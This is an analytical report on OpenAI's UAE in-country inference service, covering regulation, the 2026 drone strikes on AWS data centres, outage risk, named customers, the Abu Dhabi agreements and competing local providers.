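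UAE inference changes little in this respect for an Emirati bank or hospital, because the authorities could already order it to hand over its records. It makes more difference to a foreign company that chooses the UAE for a workspace used by staff in several countries. The staff's prompts would then be in the UAE, within reach of its authorities, while US courts could still give orders to OpenAI. Even if the company held its own encryption keys, its data might not stay private, since the authorities could order its UAE office to decrypt the data.

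### Whether regulators have approved the service

No UAE regulator appears to have said publicly that OpenAI's service meets its rules. OpenAI's El Hamzawi said that in-country deployment would let a bank meet the region's strict requirements, but he cited no regulator. Fast Company Middle East wrote in the same article that how fully the service satisfies regulators across every sector "is still being worked out".

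A regulator may have approved a particular customer's use without the public knowing, because banks and hospitals don't usually publish their correspondence with regulators. Such an approval might depend on that customer's data, contract and safeguards, so another organisation could not assume it would also be approved. The extra approval that OpenAI requires for UAE API projects does not replace a regulator's approval.

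In May 2025, Abu Dhabi health officials said that companies need no exception for cloud services that store and process data in the UAE. This is the nearest thing to a public endorsement, but the officials were talking about cloud services in general, and OpenAI did not yet offer even storage in the country.

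## War damage and the risk of relying on one country

When OpenAI promises to use only GPUs in the UAE, it cannot move customers' work abroad if those GPUs fail. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the country, and Amazon still had not restored normal service in November. No public report links the attacks to an outage of OpenAI's UAE inference, and in July OpenAI listed Amazon as handling its customers' data only in the United States.

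### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war began in February. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The UAE defence ministry counted 137 missiles and 209 drones on 28 February, according to Baxtel, a data centre directory.

At about 4.30 the next afternoon, UAE time, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre and started a fire, according to the public log of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026). The fire department shut off the power, including the generators. AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones, so that a fault in one should leave the other two running. AWS told customers that anyone using several zones was unaffected. A second zone lost power about 17 hours after the first strike.

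AWS at first described both failures as local power problems. Late on 2 March, US time, it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its buildings in the UAE and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) noted that some of the damage came from the water used to put out fires.

AWS's forecasts for the UAE got steadily worse:

| Date | What AWS told its UAE customers |
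|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery was "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March | Recovery would take at least a day |
| 30 April | Recovery would take several months |
| 15 September | AWS could not restore data held only in the first zone |
| 13 November | The region was still disrupted |

In the November copy of the log, AWS still marked more than 130 services in the UAE as disrupted, including Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers. The third zone had worked normally in early March, but by September AWS counted it as affected, without explaining why.

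Bahrain fared worse because it lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS cannot recover anything that customers kept only there. Money was probably not the main obstacle to recovery, since Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure that year.

### Who lost access

The failures also affected companies that rent Amazon's machines to run their own services. The software company Red Hat recorded problems with its UAE clusters in *AWS Outage* (2026). Aiven, which runs databases for other businesses, stopped creating new services in both regions and advised customers to move out of them. MongoDB, another database company, was still reporting "significant impairments" in the UAE on 3 September in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Its customers in Bahrain could not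 move their databases out or restore them from backups.

AWS suspended some charges while the regions were down. After two months, the waived charges came to an estimated $150 million, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica article.

The customers that recovered fastest moved their operations elsewhere. Careem, a Dubai company best known for its ride-hailing app, did so overnight. In September AWS said that most UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Most customers in Bahrain moved out between the first strike in March and the loss of the second zone in April, after which those who had waited could no longer do so.

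On 2 March AWS advised UAE customers to recover their systems in another region, "ideally in Europe". That was good advice for an app like Careem's, but a hospital that moved patient records abroad would have needed an official exception from Article 13 of the health data law or risked a fine.

### What OpenAI's customers could expect in an outage

An ordinary API request has "no processing constraint," according to OpenAI's sample code, so OpenAI can run it on GPUs in another country if one site fails. OpenAI gives up that option for requests that use UAE inference residency.

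OpenAI does not explain in its help article or API documentation what a ChatGPT user in a UAE workspace would see if the local GPUs went down. OpenAI could refuse the request, queue it, or make an exception and run it abroad. Running it abroad would break the promise as written, because OpenAI says GPU execution happens "exclusively in-region" and doesn't list outages among the reasons it may send work elsewhere. A queue could cover an outage of a few seconds but not a few months. Refusal therefore seems most likely, but a customer should get the answer in writing, because a silent switch to Europe might suit a consultancy but might put a hospital in breach of the law.

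Turning off inference residency during an outage would only partly solve the problem. The change would apply to new conversations, so employees could start those on GPUs elsewhere but might not be able to continue the work they had open.

Their saved work could also be at risk. OpenAI keeps backups and replicas in the selected region but does not say whether they are in more than one building. If they were all in one building, a strike like the one on Amazon's first zone could destroy every copy. An organisation that relies on its ChatGPT files should keep its own copies of the important ones in a separate location.

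API customers have more ways to prepare for an outage. If a project has no fixed region, a developer's software can try the UAE address first and send the request to the European one if that fails. A bank could allow this for questions about public documents but hold requests involving customers' letters until the UAE service returns. If the project is fixed to the UAE, the bank would need a second project as a fallback. API customers who use Zero Data Retention also have less saved content to lose.

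### Uptime commitments

OpenAI's clearest uptime commitment is 99.9%, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. It applies to Scale Tier, in which an enterprise customer pays in advance for a set amount of capacity on one version of a model, for at least 30 days. OpenAI lists Scale Tier as compatible with data residency, but it does not say whether customers can buy it for the UAE or whether the 99.9% would apply to the UAE on its own.

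OpenAI also offers a faster paid mode, and some enterprise contracts give customers credits when it misses its speed targets. The commitment covers slow responses, so it is not much help to a customer whose requests get no response.

For everyone else, the contract matters more. According to Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, OpenAI's standard enterprise agreement has no published uptime commitment. Redress Compliance is a consultancy with an interest in finding gaps in contracts, so its claim should be checked against the agreement itself.

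Even a strong commitment usually provides credits and does not restore service. Redress Compliance says that European customers of Microsoft's OpenAI service who cannot move to American regions for residency reasons may have no remedy but the credit.

Outages in the UAE could also be hard to see from outside. OpenAI reports availability for all tiers and models together, according to *Elevated failures for some users joining ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu workspaces*, its status notice about a different problem. If UAE customers sent one in every thousand requests and all of theirs failed for a whole day, the overall figure for that day would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The lack of any reported UAE outage is therefore weak evidence that the service has been reliable.

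### One site or two

OpenAI could reduce the risk without breaking its promise by running the service from two sites in the UAE, but it has not said whether it does. A second site would help less if the same event could disable both.

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose each site loses 20 hours a year to ordinary faults, such as a broken cooling system. Each site also has a 5% chance each year of an attack that closes it for 180 days. With one site, the expected downtime from attacks is 5% of 180 days, which is 9 days, or 216 hours, a year.

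If two sites can each handle all the work, the service stops only when both are down. Ordinary faults would rarely take down both at once. The risk from attacks depends mainly on how likely the second site is to go down if the first one does.

| Set-up | Ordinary faults | Attacks | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 20 hours | 216 hours | 236 hours |
| Two sites, 5% chance that the second goes down too | 3 minutes | 11 hours | 11 hours |
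| Two sites, 50% chance | 3 minutes | 108 hours | 108 hours |
| Two sites, 100% chance | 3 minutes | 216 hours | 216 hours |

The 5% row treats the attacks as unrelated, and the second site then removes about 95% of the downtime. At 50% it removes just over half, and at 100% it removes only the ordinary faults. (The table assumes that the two closures fully overlap. It leaves out cases where a fault stops one site while an attack has closed the other, which add an hour at most.)

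The risk is also more uneven than these averages suggest. In the 50% row, attacks cause no downtime in 97.5% of years and a six-month outage in the other 2.5%. A bank has to plan for the six-month outage rather than for an average of 108 hours.

Amazon's experience suggests that 5% is much too low for two sites in the same war. Its second UAE zone failed about 17 hours after the first. AWS began investigating that failure and another in Bahrain, several hundred kilometres away, within about three minutes of each other. One war is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that distance within the Gulf offers limited protection.

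Amazon had also designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of only one zone, and the service kept working normally after the first strike. When the second zone failed, customers had trouble saving and retrieving data. For a time they could not start new virtual servers anywhere in the region, even in the zone that still had power. A second site for OpenAI would therefore need enough spare GPUs to take over all the work, which is expensive when the newest models are already slow to reach the UAE.

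With a backup site in Europe, expected downtime would be no higher than in the 5% row, since a war in the Gulf would be unlikely to close that site. If the true figure for two UAE sites is 50%, keeping both in the country adds about 97 hours of expected downtime a year. A hospital may have no legal alternative, but a company with no localisation rule could avoid most of that extra downtime by letting its work move abroad.

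### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of the supposed site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

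Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising its plan for the wider campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first part. The country would probably build a network of data centres in different places instead of one large site. Officials were considering putting some of them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included interceptors and jamming equipment to defend against drones and missiles, and was likely to add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

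G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" needed for the UAE's AI plans. Neither company confirmed or ruled out the redesign.

The Reuters report relies on six anonymous sources, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and schedules. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) repeated the account without independently confirming it, so it does not count as a second source.

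If the UAE builds what Reuters described, the air defences and stronger buildings would lower the 5% chance of a successful attack in the two-site example, and backup power and cooling could shorten the 180-day closure. Spreading the sites out would lower the chance of losing two at once, although a long campaign of attacks could still hit several.

The redesign affects the first phase least. Two of Reuters' sources expected that phase to go ahead at the original site with some added protection against air attack, which fits Khazna's announcement in December that it had finished the first two buildings. If OpenAI later moves its UAE inference there, customers' prompts will go to a site that Iran has publicly threatened. OpenAI has never published the address where the service now runs, and the war gives it a good reason not to. It could still tell customers in confidence how many sites it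 uses and how far apart they are.

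## Who uses it and what else is on offer

By December 2026, three organisations had publicly linked themselves to in-country inference with OpenAI's models: Emirates NBD, a large Dubai bank; ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company; and the Abu Dhabi government. Only the government says it has a system in production. Almost everything known about uptake comes from OpenAI, its customers or UAE state media, all of which have reasons to present the service as a success.

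### Named customers

OpenAI named ten UAE users in November 2025, when it publicised local data storage. Cabral's *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users* lists five companies and investors: the AI company G42, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, the developer Aldar Properties and the payments company Tabby. The other five were Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Khalifa University, NYU Abu Dhabi, the Higher Colleges of Technology and United Arab Emirates University.

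OpenAI said only that these organisations used its technology, which could mean anything from a few ChatGPT accounts to an app built on the API. Probably few of them were storing ChatGPT content in the UAE by then, because the option was less than a month old and open only to new workspaces. OpenAI had not yet promised any of them local inference.

| Organisation | What it uses or plans to use | In-country inference | Who said so |
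|---|---|---|---|
| The ten users above | OpenAI technology | Not yet on offer | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| Emirates airline | ChatGPT Enterprise | Not yet on offer | Emirates, November 2025 |
| Emirates NBD | GPT models | Yes | Emirates NBD, October 2026 |
| ADNOC | GPT models for business decisions | Yes, under a new agreement | State news agency, November 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi government | Checks on food imports | Yes, in production | State news agency, November 2026 |

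Emirates' plan covers the whole company and includes staff training, according to the Dubai Media Office. The airline may have moved to UAE storage or inference since its original announcement, but that announcement is not evidence of either.

Emirates NBD is the clearest example of a regulated business using the local GPUs. The bank says it was the first in the Middle East and North Africa to adopt GPT models on inference infrastructure inside the UAE, according to the Emirati news site 24.ae's *"الإمارات دبي الوطني" أول بنك بالمنطقة يعتمد نماذج "OpenAI" ببنية محلية* (2026).

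The bank described this infrastructure as dedicated to AI inference. When OpenAI's El Hamzawi spoke of "dedicated" GPUs in an interview for Al Bayan's *«أوبن أيه آي»: دول الخليج تتبنى نهجاً يقوم على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), he may likewise have meant that the machines run only inference, rather than that each customer gets its own.

G42's use of OpenAI's products is weak evidence that they are the best choice for an ordinary company, because G42 has business ties to OpenAI. G42 is building Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary Inception42 works with OpenAI to sell AI projects. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*.

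### Whether customers were stuck at the pilot stage

OpenAI argues that regulated customers wanted its models but could not use them widely without UAE inference. Fast Company Middle East wrote in July that the service had allowed wider deployment in banking, energy, healthcare and government, where it "had stayed stuck at the pilot stage". In September El Hamzawi told Al Bayan that the location of inference was the second obstacle, after storage, for many heavily regulated institutions. Much of the September interview repeats the July one almost word for word, so the two are effectively one source.

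In both interviews, El Hamzawi said that organisations in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Morocco were already using ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex at scale. OpenAI offers neither storage nor inference residency in Saudi Arabia or Morocco, so the lack of residency evidently did not stop some customers there from using the products.

The best independent evidence for his account is Ramakrishnan's question to Microsoft in November 2025. Ramakrishnan, whose organisation had to follow the central bank's outsourcing rules, wrote that confirmation of where data went was "critical for us to proceed with deployment". The organisation was one customer of a different service, but it had no reason to help OpenAI's marketing.

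Other large organisations appear to have adopted AI without OpenAI's UAE inference. ADNOC introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant across the company in November 2023, according to The National (2025). Emirates NBD's AI projects were already growing by June 2026, four months before the bank announced its work with OpenAI. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, whose company Evident ranks banks on AI, said that June that the bank's early investments were "beginning to translate into meaningful deployment", the Dubai Media Office reported. She singled out results in human resources, where a bank can do a lot without accessing customers' accounts.

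Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced on 6 July that it had given Microsoft 365 Copilot to 26,000 more civil servants in 27 government bodies, bringing the total to 35,000 licences. It said that all AI processing would take place within the UAE. Local processing clearly mattered to the government, which is consistent with El Hamzawi's argument, but the government could get it from Microsoft without using OpenAI's service.

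Location therefore seems to have delayed particular uses of AI, especially those involving confidential customer data, rather than whole sectors. Even in November, *How AI Is Transforming Dubai's Banking Sector* (Hancock, 2026) described the city's banks as still moving towards more advanced systems. The claim is weakest for healthcare, because none of the organisations that OpenAI or its partners have named here is a hospital.

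### The Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations at the start of November 2026, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the emirate's crown prince. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), written by the state news agency WAM and published in Gulf News, mentions in-country inference for two of the agreements, the government project and the ADNOC deal. It gives no contract values or user numbers for any of the four.

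**Government services.** Abu Dhabi and OpenAI are turning a set of government policies and regulations into a form that software can read. An AI system then helps officials check applications for permits and certificates, linking each assessment to the relevant rule. The first pilot, with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, covers food imports. For example, the system might flag a missing certificate for a cheese shipment and point to the rule that requires it, but an official would still make the decision.

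WAM reported that this pilot was "already in production" and ran on OpenAI's UAE inference residency, with the model on GPUs in UAE data centres. This is the most specific public confirmation that anyone uses the service. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the same details but took them from the Abu Dhabi Media Office, so it does not independently confirm where the model runs.

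Technically, the pilot could work just as well with GPUs abroad. Local inference matters because importers' applications may contain commercial information that the government would rather keep in the country. If those applications arrive as PDFs, the authority would also need to know where the text is extracted.

A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year. OpenAI most likely opened UAE inference between January and June, so the government may have been one of the first users of that service. Essaid's headline claim is that processing times will fall "from days to minutes", but testing that would require figures from the pilot. The government also aims to become the world's first "AI-native" government, though *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*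 (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports only one pilot so far.

**ADNOC**, the oil company, will use OpenAI's models to connect its operational, investment and commercial decisions, with help from Inception42. WAM reported that the models would run on "in-country inference infrastructure in the UAE". This probably means OpenAI's inference residency, although WAM used that name only for the government pilot. MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) describes a multi-year partnership that includes OpenAI's platform for connecting and coordinating AI agents.

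According to WAM, the deal makes ADNOC the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "frontier technology". This claim is doubtful because of ENERGYai, an earlier ADNOC system for tasks such as analysing seismic data. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that ENERGYai would use OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, with a first working version due in mid-2025. MEED's narrower claim, that ADNOC is the first energy company to use the agent platform, is more plausible. ADNOC has not committed to a single supplier. The National reported that it had signed a deal with Microsoft a year earlier to develop and deploy AI agents across its operations.

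Altman said that ADNOC would use the models for its hardest and most valuable problems, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI's public UAE service is not well suited to that, because in late November it still lacked the GPT-6 generation and workspace agents. ADNOC may have negotiated broader access than other customers have. Otherwise it will have to start with older models or send some of its work abroad.

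Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI will apply AI to investment analysis, finding opportunities and assessing risk. By 1 December, Technical Review Middle East's *MENA enterprise AI adoption grows as OpenAI expands regional team* described the deal more tentatively, with the partners working to "explore" how AI could help investment teams monitor assets. WAM did not mention in-country inference for this deal, though a fund that handles confidential bids might well want it.

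Under a five-year agreement, Inception42 and OpenAI will promote AI in government, business and education and build products for large UAE organisations. OpenAI supplies the models and engineers, and Inception42 supplies consultants and its own AI expertise. WAM did not say that this work has to run in the UAE, or name any participating school or university.

A customer that buys through Inception42 should ask whether Inception42's staff can see the customer's prompts and files. OpenAI's residency promise covers OpenAI's systems, and a consultant's access would depend on the consultant's own contract.

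OpenAI is also hiring people to sell directly. On 30 November it announced a vice president of sales and a head of partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa, both on its Dubai leadership team.

### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE

Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that in February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for the government. Unnamed people familiar with the project said it would reflect the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not final.

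Training a new model for this would cost too much, so OpenAI would adjust an existing one with further training, for instance to make it fluent in Emirati Arabic. The results are hard to control, because a model can answer the same question in different ways and users can sometimes word their prompts to get around its restrictions.

The public would still get the global version of ChatGPT, changed only where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI planned to tell users when a restriction applied. In a hypothetical example from Albergotti, someone who asked about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might see a message that the request violated local law.

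A notice like that at least shows the user that something is missing. A model trained to favour a political line could give a slanted answer that looks like any other, and Albergotti mentioned no notice for the government version. Training a model this way seems more troubling than withholding content with a notice, even if only officials use the model.

It is unclear what became of the project. In July El Hamzawi said, in Fast Company Middle East's paraphrase, that OpenAI's approach was to build the strongest general models in as many languages as possible "rather than building separate regional versions". He was discussing whether Arab companies need models designed for Arabic, so his answer does not rule out extra training for one government. Neither WAM's account of the November agreements nor Technical Review Middle East's later list of OpenAI's work with Inception42 mentions a special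 ChatGPT.

UAE inference residency does not determine what a model may say. OpenAI could run its ordinary model in Abu Dhabi without political changes, or apply Emirati restrictions to a model running in Virginia. Inference residency depends on the workspace, whereas a restriction based on national law would more naturally depend on the user's location. A company that cares about both residency and content restrictions should ask OpenAI about each.

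### What buyers ask

Ramakrishnan's post is a useful model for such questions because it covers much more than the GPU's location. It received an anonymous reply within 90 minutes. The same questions apply to OpenAI's own service, and the company's public documents give much the same answers.

| Question | Anonymous reply about Microsoft, November 2025 | OpenAI's published position, November 2026 |
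|---|---|---|
| Does the model run only in the UAE? | It is designed to | Yes, for GPU work |
| Can any data leave? | Yes, including shortened prompts and metadata for monitoring | Yes, including content during text extraction |
| How long does data stay abroad? | A short time, with no figure | A short time, with no figure |
| When will everything stay in the UAE? | On the roadmap, with no public date | On the roadmap, with no public date |

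OpenAI's position is firmer on the first question because OpenAI makes a commitment, while the anonymous reply only describes a design. Neither gives a compliance officer much useful information on the other questions. Microsoft may have improved its terms in the year since, so a buyer should get the current ones from Microsoft.

Ramakrishnan also asked what encryption and contract terms would protect any data that left. The reply cited Microsoft's standard data protection agreement and suggested that customers send their own logs to storage in the UAE. Customers can control where they store those logs, but this does not affect the samples Microsoft takes for monitoring.

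### Other models that run in the UAE

UAE organisations can buy local inference from companies other than OpenAI. These companies differ in which models they offer and how much they promise.

| Service | Models | Place of inference | Operator | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with inference residency | GPT-5.6 family in ChatGPT; three models in the API | UAE, at an undisclosed site | Undisclosed | GPU work stays in the UAE |
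| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models | UAE, in Microsoft's UAE North region | Microsoft | None found in the forum reply for monitoring data |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot for the Abu Dhabi government | Not specified | UAE | Microsoft | All AI processing stays in the UAE, according to the government |
| Core42 Compass | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | UAE, if the customer chooses in-country deployment | Core42 | "Full sovereign controls" |
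| Telnyx | Kimi K2.6 | Dubai | Telnyx | Prompts and answers do not go to the US or EU for computing |

Microsoft is the most direct competitor because it sells OpenAI's models and may also host OpenAI's UAE service. If it does, both services would run on Microsoft's GPUs, and customers might choose between them based on contract terms and available models. Microsoft also has a head start with the Abu Dhabi government, which has made Copilot its standard AI tool for office work. That leaves OpenAI with more specialised jobs there, such as the food import checks.

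In August 2025, Core42, a G42 company, made two of OpenAI's open-weight models available through its API, Compass (Core42, 2025). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so OpenAI never needs to receive the prompts. An organisation could run the model and the text-extraction software on its own servers in the UAE, and base the staff who maintain them there too. An Abu Dhabi hospital has to keep all of an AI system's computing in the country, and this arrangement could meet that requirement more completely than OpenAI's hosted service.

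The drawbacks are lower capability and more work. Both models are older than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has already replaced in UAE workspaces. A hospital that ran one itself would need its own GPUs and misuse checks. Core42 advertises speeds of up to 3,000 tokens per second per user, enough to produce a 1,000-token answer in about a third of a second. However, it offers several kinds of chip and does not say whether customers can get that speed in the UAE.

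"Sovereign" can also mean several things in these offers. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for what they called a sovereign cloud. According to Inc. Arabia, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described Core42's product as "powered by Azure" with added controls from a Core42 platform called Insight. A buyer who wants to avoid an American provider would need to check whose cloud an Emirati-branded product runs on.

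Telnyx runs Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on its own GPUs in Dubai. Telnyx's API follows the style of OpenAI's Chat Completions, so switching may take little new code. Telnyx also stores usage logs in the UAE for customers who choose that region, whereas OpenAI's residency promise excludes usage data. Customers set the regions for storage and inference separately. Some organisations may have policies against Chinese models, even when an American company runs them locally.

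Anthropic and Google sell competing models, and a UAE buyer would need to ask each company which models it runs in the country and what it guarantees. A company with a local data centre may still run its models elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, stored customers' data in the UAE for months before it promised to run a model there. Buyers can also reach Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock service, but Bedrock was still disrupted in the UAE in mid-November after the drone strikes.
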